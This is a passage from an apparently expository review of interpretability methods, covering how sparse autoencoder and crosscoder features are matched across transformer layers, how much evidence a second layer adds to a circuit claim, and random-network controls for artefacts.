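- If s(R) is low but s(M) or s(A) is high, the layer may have created the feature.
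- If all three are low, similarity of direction doesn't explain where the feature came from.

The method uses only the weights of the SAEs and requires no text. Linking the best matches from layer to layer produces a flow graph, which shows where a feature first appears and what it turns into.

Laptev and colleagues tested the matches at layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, by removing the matched predecessor from the activations and checking whether the target latent switched off. Removing the closest match switched the target off far more often than removing one picked at random from the five closest, so similarity of direction is some evidence of a causal link. Removing a predecessor had less effect when the target had another active one, for example when one was in the residual stream and the other in the MLP output. Many latents therefore seem to be partly carried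 forward and partly written anew, and none of the five relations alone describes them completely.

One weakness of the method is that every latent has a closest match, however poor. The flow graph for a layer 24 latent about particle physics includes a node labelled as attending to the token "paint", which could be a bad match or a bad label. Thresholds help, but Laptev and colleagues had to set them separately for each layer. Small changes of direction also add up along a chain. If each step has a cosine similarity of 0.9 and the changes are unrelated, the two ends of a six-step chain have a similarity of about 0.9⁶, or 0.53. Two latents can also have similar directions without being active on the same tokens. Laptev and colleagues found similarity of direction a good proxy for joint activity, but Balcells and colleagues had found it less useful on its own than correlations between activations.

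Two latents can be correlated even though unrelated mechanisms activate them. For example, latents for the Eiffel Tower and French cuisine might both be active in travel guides. Balcells and colleagues checked their correlations against ablations and found that the strength of a correlation was only weakly related to the size of the causal effect. They also warn that a correlation may be spurious if two latents are active together on fewer than about ten tokens, which happens easily because most latents are rarely active.

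### Sharing one dictionary between layers

Another way to avoid the matching problem is to train a single dictionary for several layers. Lawson and colleagues trained one ordinary SAE on residual-stream vectors from every layer, treating each vector as a separate training example. Each latent then stands for the same direction at every layer. They expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on at the layers above.

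Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but on any one token a latent was usually active at only one. For example, a latent might be active only at layer 4 on half of its tokens and only at layer 12 on the other half. The variance of its layer number would be 16 over all its tokens but zero within each token. In eight models with up to about three billion parameters, the variance for a single latent over all its tokens was 54 to 88% of the variance over all latents. The variance within one token was only around 1 to 10% of the latent's variance over all its tokens. A chart that pools many tokens can therefore make a latent appear to persist across layers, even though it rarely does so on a single token.

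A feature can remain in the stream even if its latent is active at only one layer. The SAE in these experiments allowed only 32 latents to be active per vector, so a carried feature could drop out of the 32 strongest when later layers added larger ones, even though its reading along w stayed the same. A feature whose direction changes between layers would also pass from one latent to another. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for such changes with the tuned lens, a set of learned linear maps that translate each layer's vectors towards their form at the last layer, and the results stayed qualitatively the same. However, the maps were optimised to predict the model's output, not to align features, so changes of direction could still account for some of the pattern.

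Lindsey and colleagues designed the crosscoder to allow for such changes. It has one list of latents for all layers but a separate encoder and decoder for each layer. The activations of the latents on a given token are

f = ReLU(Σ W_enc(L) x(L) + b)

where x(L) is the activation vector at layer L, the sum runs over all layers, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder for layer L then rebuilds x(L) from f. Two layers have the same feature, in this sense, if one latent helps to rebuild both, whatever its direction at each. The criterion is activity on the same inputs, where Lawson and colleagues' is an identical direction.

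In an 18-layer model, the directions of most crosscoder features were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature remained strong. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the stream does not just carry these features passively. In a further experiment on a single MLP, they found many features both before and after it, often with rather different directions. The MLP seems to relay these features without changing their content. A layer that does this removes part of the reading along w and writes a similar amount along a new direction w′. The layer does more than leave the feature in place, but it gives the network no new information about the text.

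A crosscoder can exaggerate how many layers a feature spans. Researchers have usually judged this by the length of the latent's decoder vector at each layer. In Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, the comparison is with a test of what the latent depends on. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models, set the input from one layer at a time to zero, and measured the relative change S(L) in the latent's activation. Their measure of functional coherence is

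ΣS(L) / max S(L)

which is 1 if the latent depends on one layer and 8 if it depends equally on all eight. Replacing S(L) with the length of the decoder vector gives norm coherence. In Pythia-410M, average norm coherence was above 7 and average functional coherence about 2. A latent that seemed to span nearly all the layers thus took most of its activation from one or two.

Demou and colleagues regard this as a failure of crosscoders to learn features that span layers, but part of it could arise without such a failure. If the stream carries a feature through all eight layers, the encoder needs to read it at only one layer, and functional coherence will be low however well the feature persists. Either way, long decoder vectors are poor evidence that several layers contribute. Demou and colleagues' improved crosscoder roughly doubles functional coherence, mainly because training hides random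 layers from the encoder and so rewards latents that draw on many of them. The higher values therefore partly reflect the training method and don't directly measure a property of the model.

### Predicted successors and matching labels

Kaneko and colleagues make the connection between layers part of training. Their method encodes the stream at one layer as a sparse list of latents, uses that list to predict the stream at the next layer, and encodes the prediction with the next layer's encoder. Training minimises the difference between this list and the next layer's actual list. To measure how clearly a latent has a successor, they multiply its decoder direction by the next layer's encoder and compute the share of the total weight that goes to its five strongest targets. In GPT-2 Large, this share was 54.5% with their method and 23.1% with ordinary SAEs. It was 20.7% when they forced all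 layers to use the same encoder, so giving latents the same index at every layer does not by itself make them correspond.

The training rewards latents that have clear successors, so the persistence it finds may partly reflect the training itself. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on ablation and steering experiments for independent support. Those experiments show that the latents matter for the output, but not that a particular latent persists. A feature with no clear successor may also be less likely to get one of the 32 active places in each list, in which case the dictionary would make the model look more continuous than it is.

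The easiest method is to compare labels, as the researcher in the invented example did. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) offers some support for it. The study measured how similar the automatically written labels were for pairs of latents at layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2. Average label similarity was 0.682 for pairs with very similar directions and 0.157 for pairs with dissimilar directions. In Gemma-2-2B the figures were 0.61 and 0.32. But most of the closely matched pairs in GPT-2 were latents for a single name, such as "Cruz" or "Scott", which are about the easiest latents to label consistently, so the result provides little evidence about broader labels such as "mentions France".

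Labels can be an unreliable guide to whether latents match. Neighbouring panic latents have correlations of at least 0.97, but GPT-3.5's labels for them range from instances of the word "panic" at layer 2 to a sense of urgency or crisis at layer 4, so comparing labels might have missed the match. Comparing labels can also suggest a false match, since the general and the court-specific latents for "evidence" could easily both have received the label "evidence". Balcells and colleagues found wrong labels by looking for highly correlated neighbours whose labels disagreed.

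### How many features persist, and how far

Estimates of how many features persist from one layer to the next depend on the criterion for a match. Balcells and colleagues counted a latent as passed through if its correlation with some latent at the next layer was at least 0.95. By this strict standard, more than half of the latents in GPT-2 small appear or disappear at each layer, and about 80% do in the later layers.

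Nothing drops out of the residual stream by itself, so a latent that disappears needs an explanation. The next SAE may fail to represent a feature that is still there. If so, the feature should appear in the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the stream that the SAE does not rebuild. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing features there and found no sign of them. They suggest that the features may have split or merged, so that other latents now represent the same content.

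Laptev and colleagues report a different result for the later layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents whose only active predecessor is in the stream rises from about layer 16, and fewer new features come from the MLPs after layer 18. They also cite Balagansky and colleagues, who matched latents one to one by their SAE weights and found that most features in the stream change relatively little between layers. The disagreement with Balcells and colleagues may come from differences between the models, but the two groups also counted differently. Balcells and colleagues counted each dictionary entry once, however rarely it was active. Laptev and colleagues sampled tokens and counted the latents active on them, which gives more weight to common latents. They also required only that the predecessor be active at the same time. If common features persist across layers and rare ones don't, both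 results could be right.

Neither result shows how many features survive from layer 16 to layer 22. If exactly half of the latents passed through at each step, the share that survived all six steps could be anywhere from zero to 50%. It would be 50% if the same latents passed through every time, and about 1.6% if each step kept a random half. The panic latents suggest that some features survive repeatedly. In GPT-2 Large, Kaneko and colleagues followed a feature for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", from layer 14 to layer 17. Other features they followed changed between layers. One for reported speech split into content and attribution, and one for local syntax gradually lost its match in later layers. Lindsey and colleagues report that many crosscoder features have sizeable decoder vectors at most or all of the 18 layers. That would make them the longest-lived features,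 but Demou and colleagues found this kind of evidence misleading.

### Counting a carried feature once

A feature that persists across layers makes a circuit look larger than it is if each layer's copy is counted separately. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two features are present at five successive layers. The MLPs of the third and fourth layers combine the two into a third feature, which is then present at the last three. Separate SAEs would find 13 latents, five for each of the original features and three for the new one. Most of the arrows between them would only show a feature causing its own presence at the next layer. An ideal crosscoder would find three features and show how two of them produce the third. By the same reasoning, a circuit should count a feature only once if the residual stream carries it through ten layers. Drawing it as a chain of ten latents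 would add nine edges that represent no computation.

Experiments with crosscoders suggest that SAEs trained on different layers often learn the same feature. With the same total number of latents, one crosscoder for all 18 layers described the activations considerably better than 18 separate SAEs did, because it didn't have to learn the same feature again at each layer. However, it needed about twice as much computing power to reach the same loss.

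Merging the copies also shortens the causal chain. If a latent at layer 10 depends on a feature that first appeared at layer 1, a researcher can connect the two directly and skip the copies in between. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the resulting account probably differs from what the model does. If layer 6 had amplified the feature or changed its direction, the shortcut would leave that out. A crosscoder also treats features as the same when they are active on the same inputs, so it can combine a carried copy with a second computation of the same property. The circuit would then count two computations as one.

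A single crosscoder latent therefore doesn't prove that a feature persists across layers. For the two "mentions France" latents, the researcher could measure what layers 17 to 22 write along the layer 16 latent's direction, then remove that latent's contribution after layer 16 and measure how strongly the layer 22 latent still activates. If the later layers write little in that direction and the layer 22 latent almost stops activating, the researcher has measured the same feature twice, and the second measurement provides little evidence about whether there is a circuit between the two layers.

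## How much a second layer adds when layers are not independent

Suppose the researcher in the invented example had found as clear an effect at layer 16 as at layer 22. The argument for counting the second result as further support has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The result at layer 22 is more probable if the circuit claim is true than if it is false.
2. The result at layer 16 is also more probable if the claim is true than if it is false.
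3. The two layers could have disagreed.
4. So the two results together support the claim more than the first does alone.

The first premise needs a baseline. Suppose 80% of latents that belong to the circuit lower the logit difference by at least 1, and 20% of irrelevant latents that passed the same selection do too. The result is then four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The 20% is easy to underestimate, because the researcher picked this latent from thousands, partly for its large effect.

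The second premise should be that, given the result already found at layer 22, the result at layer 16 is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Without that condition, the conclusion doesn't follow, because whatever produced the result at layer 22 may also produce the one at layer 16. For example, if the wording of the prompts makes any latent for a country look important, it will probably do so at both layers.

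With the condition added, the third premise follows from the second, since a result that is certain whether the claim is true or false can't be more probable in one case than in the other. But the possibility of disagreement is not enough, because disagreement may be very unlikely, or equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Mechanistic Validity, a website on standards of evidence in interpretability, requires researchers to state in advance which metric, threshold and dataset would count against their claim. The researcher in the example never did. Anyone who can search a whole dictionary for a latent that seems to mean the same thing, and who accepts any average drop above zero as agreement, will rarely find that two layers disagree.

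### What kind of replication a second layer is

What a replication can show depends on what the researcher varies. Machery (2020), in *What Is a Replication?*, defines a replication as an experiment that draws a new sample of the components that the original experiment treated as random factors. A random factor is one whose particular values matter only as a sample from a larger population, like the volunteers in a psychology experiment. A fixed factor is one whose values the experimenter chose for their own sake, like the dose of a drug. On this account, replications serve only to assess whether the original experiment is reliable.

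In an ablation experiment, the prompts are a random factor if the claim concerns all questions about capital cities. The SAE's random initialization is another if the claim concerns the network rather than one particular dictionary. The layer is harder to treat as a random factor, because layers come in a fixed order and do different things, and the researcher usually picks one for its place in that order. If the layer is a fixed factor, an analysis of layer 16 on the same prompts resamples the dictionary at most. By Machery's definition of replication, it is mainly a new experiment on a related question.

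Psychologists also distinguish direct replications, which repeat the original procedure as closely as possible, from conceptual ones, which test the same hypothesis by a different procedure. Machery considers the concept of conceptual replication confused and wants to dissolve the dispute over which kind is worth more. Matarese replies in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication* that the distinction exists for deep-rooted reasons. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021) object in *Discussion* that Machery's account differs little from an existing one and that it restricts too tightly what one may generalise from a replication. The second objection matters for circuits because a researcher who tests layers 16 and 22 usually wants to conclude something about the layers in between.

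Even if the distinction between direct and conceptual replication is sound, testing a second layer is neither. A direct replication would test layer 22 again with new prompts, since the computation is deterministic and the old prompts would give the same numbers apart from rounding. A conceptual replication would test the claim in another way, for example by patching activations from the Italy prompt into the France prompt. Moving to layer 16 changes only where the measurement is taken, and the residual stream connects the two layers. The model, prompts and code stay the same, so any of them could introduce an error into both results.

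### The odds after a second result

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the gain. Let H be the circuit claim, A the rival claim that the results are an artefact, and E₁ and E₂ the results at the first and second layer. Then

odds after both = prior odds × [P(E₁|H) / P(E₁|A)] × [P(E₂|E₁, H) / P(E₂|E₁, A)]

Each bracket is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is under H than under A. The second ratio is conditional on the first result, a condition missing from the original second premise.

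Suppose the prior odds of H are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and the first result has a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds become even, or 50%. If the second result were independent of the first and also had a ratio of 4, the odds would rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. But suppose a pattern seen at one layer turns up at the next with probability 0.9, whether it comes from a true circuit or an artefact. The second ratio is then 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the probability stays at 50%, and multiplying by 4 again would wrongly raise it to 80%.

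In between, an artefact may recur less reliably than a true circuit. If it recurs with probability 0.5, the second ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and H rises to 64%. A failure to replicate would have been stronger evidence, with a ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and would have lowered H to 17%. The weight of a second layer therefore depends mostly on how often artefacts recur. The researcher could estimate this by running the same procedure on latents unrelated to the answer. Among those that wrongly look important at layer 22, the share with a counterpart that looks important at layer 16 can serve as an estimate of P(E₂|E₁, A).

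The ratio can also fall below 1. If the claim is that layers 17 to 22 compute something new from the layer 16 feature, the main alternative is persistence. Near-identical activations at the two layers might have a probability of 0.95 under persistence but only 0.6 under a real computation, which would usually change the feature somewhat. Starting from even odds, this result would lower the probability of the computation to 39%. The same pair of results can therefore support the claim that the model uses a France feature and count against the claim that a circuit connects the two layers.

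### How many measurements the layers are worth

Another way to express the overlap is as a number of independent measurements. Suppose that n layers each give an estimate of the same quantity, that their errors are equally large, and that the errors at any two layers have the correlation r. The average of the n estimates is then as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. (Survey statisticians use the same formula for interviews with several members of each household.) If r is 0, every layer counts in full, and if r is 1, all of them together count as one. With r = 0.8, two layers count as 1.1. All 26 layers of a model such as Gemma 2 2B count as 1.2, and no number of layers would count as more than 1.25. In this case 80% of the variance of each error is common to all layers, and averaging shrinks only the remaining 20%.

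The formula assumes that every pair of layers has the same correlation, but layers that are far apart are probably less correlated than neighbours. Layer 17's stream differs from layer 16's by the output of one layer, while layer 26's differs from layer 1's by the output of 25. Suppose instead that the correlation is 0.8 for neighbours and shrinks by a factor of 0.8 with each further layer. Layers 16 and 22 would then have a correlation of 0.26 and count as 1.6 independent layers, and all 26 layers would count as about 3.5. Distant layers therefore add more evidence than the formula implies, as long as the correlation between their errors falls with distance. An error that comes from the prompts or the code affects every layer, so it keeps the correlation above zero at any distance.

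The correlation r is hard to measure because it is a correlation between the errors in the two layers' estimates, and a single analysis yields only one pair of estimates. A researcher would have to repeat the whole analysis many times, with fresh prompts and newly trained dictionaries, and check whether the two estimates tend to be too high or too low together. A correlation between the activations of two latents, such as the panic latents in GPT-2 small, is a different quantity.

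### Whether varied evidence is always stronger

In the calculations so far, varied evidence gives more support than repeated evidence, and many philosophers of science took this to be true in general. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001) defines the variety-of-evidence thesis as the claim that a hypothesis gains more support from evidence of several kinds than from more uniform evidence. On a natural reading, positive results from several independent instruments should count for more than repeated positive results from one. Testing a second layer resembles using the same instrument again, so if the thesis has exceptions, a second layer might add more support than it seems to.

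It does have exceptions in the model of Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. An instrument in their model is either fully reliable, in which case its reports are always correct, or fully unreliable, in which case it gives a positive report with probability a, whatever the truth. Let q be the probability that it is reliable. Two positive reports from one instrument then have the probability

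q + (1 − q)a² if the tested fact is real, and (1 − q)a² if it isn't.

For one report each from two independent instruments, the probabilities are

[q + (1 − q)a]² and [(1 − q)a]².

Suppose a fact has even prior odds and each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable (q = 0.2). If unreliable instruments give positive reports 20% of the time (a = 0.2), two positive reports from the same instrument raise the probability of the fact to 88%, while two from different instruments raise it to 84%. The same instrument does better here because an unreliable one would seldom give two positive reports in a row, so the second report is also evidence that the instrument is reliable. If unreliable instruments give positive reports 80% of the time, the probabilities are 58% with the same instrument and 63% with different ones. In general, two reports from the same instrument give more confirmation when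 (1 − a)(1 − q) is greater than ½. Bovens and Hartmann also prove that, in their model, a second positive report from the same instrument always adds some confirmation.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources may be systematically biased rather than random, in which case varied evidence is again stronger. Two layers are closer to this case, because wording that distorts the result at layer 22 will tend to distort it in the same direction at layer 16. A biased source in Claveau's model always gives a positive report, so a second report from it adds nothing, as in the case where the odds stayed even. But the thesis still fails in some cases. When sources are partly independent, more independence does not always mean more confirmation, and Claveau and Grenier later found other exceptions.

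The model Osimani and Landes present in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* lies between these two. In it, a biased source leans towards positive reports but still responds to the truth. They compare the likelihood ratio for a positive report from a biased source with the ratio for one from an unbiased source. If the biased source's ratio is larger, using one source twice confirms the hypothesis more than using two sources. This can happen when a biased source almost never misses a true hypothesis and gives few false positives.

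Neither exception seems likely to apply to a second layer. An analysis that searches thousands of latents for a match will often find one, even when the analysis is unreliable. There is also no obvious reason for a biased analysis to distinguish true circuits from false ones better than an unbiased one. An independent method should therefore usually add more evidence than another layer, although the models don't guarantee it.

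### Which rivals a second layer eliminates

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, thinks that independence is the wrong thing to look for. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of Clarkia pulchella moving in water. Pollen from other plants moved too, which counted against explaining the motion by the grains' unusual size and shape. Powdered minerals also moved, which counted against a vital force in living matter. The physicist Jean Perrin later cited such experiments to argue that the motion comes from movements within the fluid.

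These experiments were far from independent. They shared nearly everything except the particles, and a positive result with one kind of pollen made a positive result with the next more probable. Each was useful because it could rule out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. According to Schupbach, a further test counts if the favoured hypothesis strongly predicts the same result again and some remaining rival strongly predicts a different one. How much the test supports the hypothesis depends on how plausible that rival was initially and how well it had fitted the earlier results.

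Two very similar layers can still provide useful evidence if they differ in something that a rival explanation depends on. Suppose that after the result at layer 22, the circuit claim has a probability of 50% and two rival explanations have 25% each. One rival is that the result comes from a quirk of the layer 22 dictionary, and the other is that it comes from wording that all the prompts share. If the circuit is real, any further test has a 90% chance of repeating the result. If the dictionary is responsible, the chance is 10% at layer 16, which has its own dictionary, but 90% on new prompts at layer 22. If the wording is responsible, the chance is 90% at layer 16 and 10% on new prompts at layer 22. Suppose also that, under each explanation, the outcomes of different tests are independent.

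| Further tests with the same result | Circuit | Dictionary quirk | Prompt wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Layer 16 | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Layers 16 and 19 | 66% | under 1% | 33% |
| Layer 16, and new prompts at layer 22 | 90% | 5% | 5% |

Testing layer 16 nearly rules out the quirk explanation, but it makes the wording explanation more probable, because that explanation also predicts agreement between layers. A third layer would therefore add very little, and the probability of the circuit claim would stay below 67% even if all 32 layers agreed. New prompts alone would have raised it to 64%, the same as layer 16 alone. The two tests together raise it to 90% because each rules out an explanation that the other can't.

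A rival explanation and the circuit claim can both be true. Schupbach points out that a vital force and movements in the fluid could both have caused the motion. They still compete, because once someone accepts one explanation, the motion is no longer a reason to accept the other. In the same way, the wording of the prompts could produce the measured effect in a model that also has a real circuit. The earlier result doesn't support the circuit claim while the wording explains it equally well, but it does once the wording is ruled out.

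Philosophers disagree about how far this approach extends. *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses* (2020) finds that Horwich's earlier account, also based on elimination, vindicates the variety-of-evidence thesis only within a fairly narrow domain. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account where scientists compare the results of several theoretical models. Ablations are experiments on the network itself, so they are closer to Brown's experiments than to such models. The approach can show what a second layer adds even if it doesn't settle the general thesis. The table below applies it to common rivals, assuming that the researcher keeps the same prompts and code and uses a separately trained SAE for each layer.

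| Rival explanation of the layer 22 result | What it predicts at layer 16 | Does agreement eliminate it? | A better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirk of one dictionary | No matching latent, or no effect | Largely | Retrain the SAE for layer 22 |
| Coding mistake that affects only layer 22 | No effect | Yes | Independent code |
| Coding mistake that affects both layers | The same effect | No | Independent code |
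| Chance effect of a few unusual prompts | Often the same effect | Not on the same prompts | Fresh prompts of the same kind |
| Wording shared by all prompts | The same effect | No | Different sentence templates |
| Latent that matters for any text about a country | The same effect | No | Prompts about other countries |
| Abnormal state caused by the ablation | Often a similar effect | Seldom | Other replacement values, or patching |
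| Accident of one training run | The same effect | No | A model trained from another random seed |
| Persistence (as a rival to new computation between the layers) | A near-identical feature | No, agreement favours it | Remove the earlier copy and measure the later one |

### Changing the method, the training run or the model

A second method tests rival explanations that a second layer does not, but only if its assumptions also differ from the first method's. Mechanistic Validity calls agreement "mechanical" when one method's output is the other's input, for example when a researcher finds a circuit by activation patching and then confirms it by patching individual paths within it. Under a check the site borrows from psychology, two methods should agree more about the same circuit than about different circuits. The head-and-block circuits in Li and Subramani's comparison fail this check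 because they depended more on the method than on the task. A researcher can apply a similar check to layers. If the layer 22 latent for France matches the layer 16 latent for Italy about as well as it matches the layer 16 latent for France, the match is not evidence that the two layers share a France feature.

Before the Goodfire study on neurons, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues published *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They extracted circuits for four simple tasks from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training. For one of these, the indirect-object task, they first worked out the circuit in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model. They then measured how much of the ablation effect at each step of the circuit came from the heads their account assigned to it, and repeated the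 measurements at earlier checkpoints and in larger models.

The heads changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, stopped doing so just as a head six layers higher started. But the measurements for the indirect-object circuit showed no sharp shifts when heads changed roles. The heads in the account generally explained more than half of the effect at their step, and more than 70% at the step that produces the answer. The results are therefore evidence against the possibility that the account fits only one particular set of heads, which comparing layers within a single checkpoint could not test.

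The circuits differed across models, so a claim about the steps a circuit performs can replicate even when a claim about its components does not. The 160-million-parameter model lacked the duplicate-token heads that the larger ones used, and circuit size increased with model size on all four tasks, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of words that have already appeared, helped the Pythia models by suppressing the wrong name, but in GPT-2 small, heads of this kind work against the right answer.

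Checkpoints from one training run are not independent either. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of what the model has learned, much as neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream. The models of different sizes come from one family and learned from the same data. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether their results hold outside that family, and think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, would show different trends. They also used the same analysis methods throughout, so an artefact of those methods could recur at every checkpoint and in every model.

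Comparing models raises the question of what it means for two of them to have the same circuit. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, proposes five respects in which circuits in different models can correspond:

- function, for example when removing either circuit changes behaviour in a similar way
- development, when both appear at about the same point in training
- position, when both occupy similar layers, in absolute or relative terms
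- relations, when both have a similar internal structure and similar links to other components
- configuration, when both have similar properties in the space of the model's weights

Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no reason to expect head 2 in one model to match head 2 in another. Layer position is meaningful, so a feature that appears at a similar relative depth in several models is evidence of a regularity in how such models are organised. Finding the feature at two layers of one model is not evidence of such a regularity.

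Trott tried out the scheme by measuring how strongly heads attended to the token just before the current one. He used four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each size. Models of the same size developed such heads at very similar points in training, whatever the seed. Models of different sizes were somewhat less alike, as the behaviour appeared earlier, grew faster and reached a higher peak in the larger ones. Comparing seeds tests whether the heads are an accident of one set of starting weights, which agreement between layers can't do. However, Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not ablate them, so the finding doesn't show what they contribute to the output.

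A comparable study of the France feature would involve training SAEs about halfway and two-thirds of the way up several separately trained models, the relative depths of layers 16 and 22 in a 32-layer model, and then ablating the matching latents on prompts not used to choose them. If the effect appeared in every model, persistence could not explain the agreement between models, because they don't share a residual stream. Similar training text or a fault in the shared analysis code could still explain it.

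## Artefacts of the method that recur at every layer

An artefact is a finding that a method produces whether or not the network has the claimed mechanism. Suppose a search for country latents would find a convincing "mentions France" latent in 95% of dictionaries, even in a model that never used the country to choose its answer. A researcher who runs the search at layers 16 and 22 will probably find two of these latents, and one who runs it at all 32 layers will find about thirty. The layers agree because the search is the same at each one. In the odds calculation, finding the latent at the second layer would therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

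To expose an artefact, a researcher has to run the method on something that lacks the mechanism. This is easier with a neural network than with a brain, because the researcher can randomise the network's weights without changing its architecture.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At a threshold of p < 0.05, a thousand tests on noise give about fifty false positives.

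*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, an older language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. Some directions in its activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive. Testing more layers adds more chances of such false positives.

A correction for the number of tests removes false positives of this kind. It does not help when an effect is far above chance but no larger than in a random network. For such cases the paper recommends applying the same method to B randomised copies of the network and computing

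p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies the smallest possible p is 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01.

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations. A probe told positive reviews from negative ones much better than chance at every layer of the trained BERT, so the result replicated across layers. But the probe did not do significantly better at any layer than it did on 100 copies of the network with random weights. Its lead over the copies grew in the later layers, so a larger test might detect a difference there. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. Much of this information is already in the token embeddings, the vectors the model looks up at its first step, and it survives a pass through random layers.

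The random baseline can change with depth. In a test on Pythia-160m, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Using the embeddings alone, they explained about 45% of the variance. That figure fell to about 38% after the last of a series of random layers, but rose slightly in the trained model. A control at one layer therefore can't replace a control at another.

Suppose a probe for France is right 80% of the time at layer 16 and 85% at layer 22, while probes on randomly initialised copies of the network average 78% and 65%. Subtracting each layer's baseline shows that training accounts for 2 points at layer 16 and 20 at layer 22, although the raw scores look like a replication.

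Which weights to randomise depends on the question. Randomising all of them tests whether the finding depends on training. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the layers tests whether it depends on anything learned beyond the embeddings. For a claim about two layers, one could also randomise only layers 17 to 22. If the finding at layer 22 survives, it does not depend on learned computation in those layers.

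### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a control of this kind on SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained a separate SAE on the residual stream at each layer they studied. They compared the trained models with four variants:

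- the model's initial weights, before any training
- random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings and unembeddings kept
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurs, so that no word has a consistent representation

They expected the last variant to score at chance. To score an SAE, they had a language model write labels for 100 of its latents. They then gave the model passages with certain tokens marked and had it judge, from the label, whether those tokens activate the latent. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so chance is 0.5.

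In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random networks overlapped, while the variant without consistent embeddings stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also rebuilt the activations roughly as well for random networks as for trained ones. The scores differed more in small models, and a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer. But in a large model, convincing labels at successive layers are weak evidence that the layers have learned anything.

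Trained and random networks did differ in how many tokens a typical latent responds to. If p is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on a given token, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σ p log₂ p

which is 0 for a latent that is active on one token only and 3 for one equally active on eight. In trained models, the average spread rose with depth. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise. For example, in a Pythia-6.9B with random layers, the strongest examples for one layer 12 latent were all of the word "small", and those for a layer 24 latent were all of "tasks". The trained model also had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. The change from layer to layer therefore revealed learning that the average label score at each layer had missed.

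A possible explanation is that random layers preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose an activation vector is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z lists the feature activations, most of them zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can still find them. Residual connections also carry each token's embedding to later layers, whether or not the layers have learned anything. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random MLPs can also make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

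They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing real in trained models. They cite a 2024 study of chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones, but warn that board games are very different from language. Even in an easier comparison, between types of SAE, label scores often have trouble telling one from another (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025, *SAEBench*). So the random-network result counts mainly against using label scores as evidence.

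For the France example, the researcher would train SAEs at layers 16 and 22 of a randomised model and repeat the search for a matching pair. If matching pairs are about as common as in the trained model, the match is not evidence of a learned feature. This control works for labels and matches but not for the drop in logit difference, because a randomised model has no learned bias towards "Paris" that an ablation could remove.

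### Random directions inside the autoencoder

Another control leaves the model intact and randomises part of the SAE, so researchers can test effects on the output. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, training could change the directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. A third version had a random encoder.

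One of their tests edits a fact by copying selected latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", then checks whether the model places Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The table gives the results for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Variance explained, layer 12 | Variance explained, layer 19 | Editing score, layer 12 | Editing score, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
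| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

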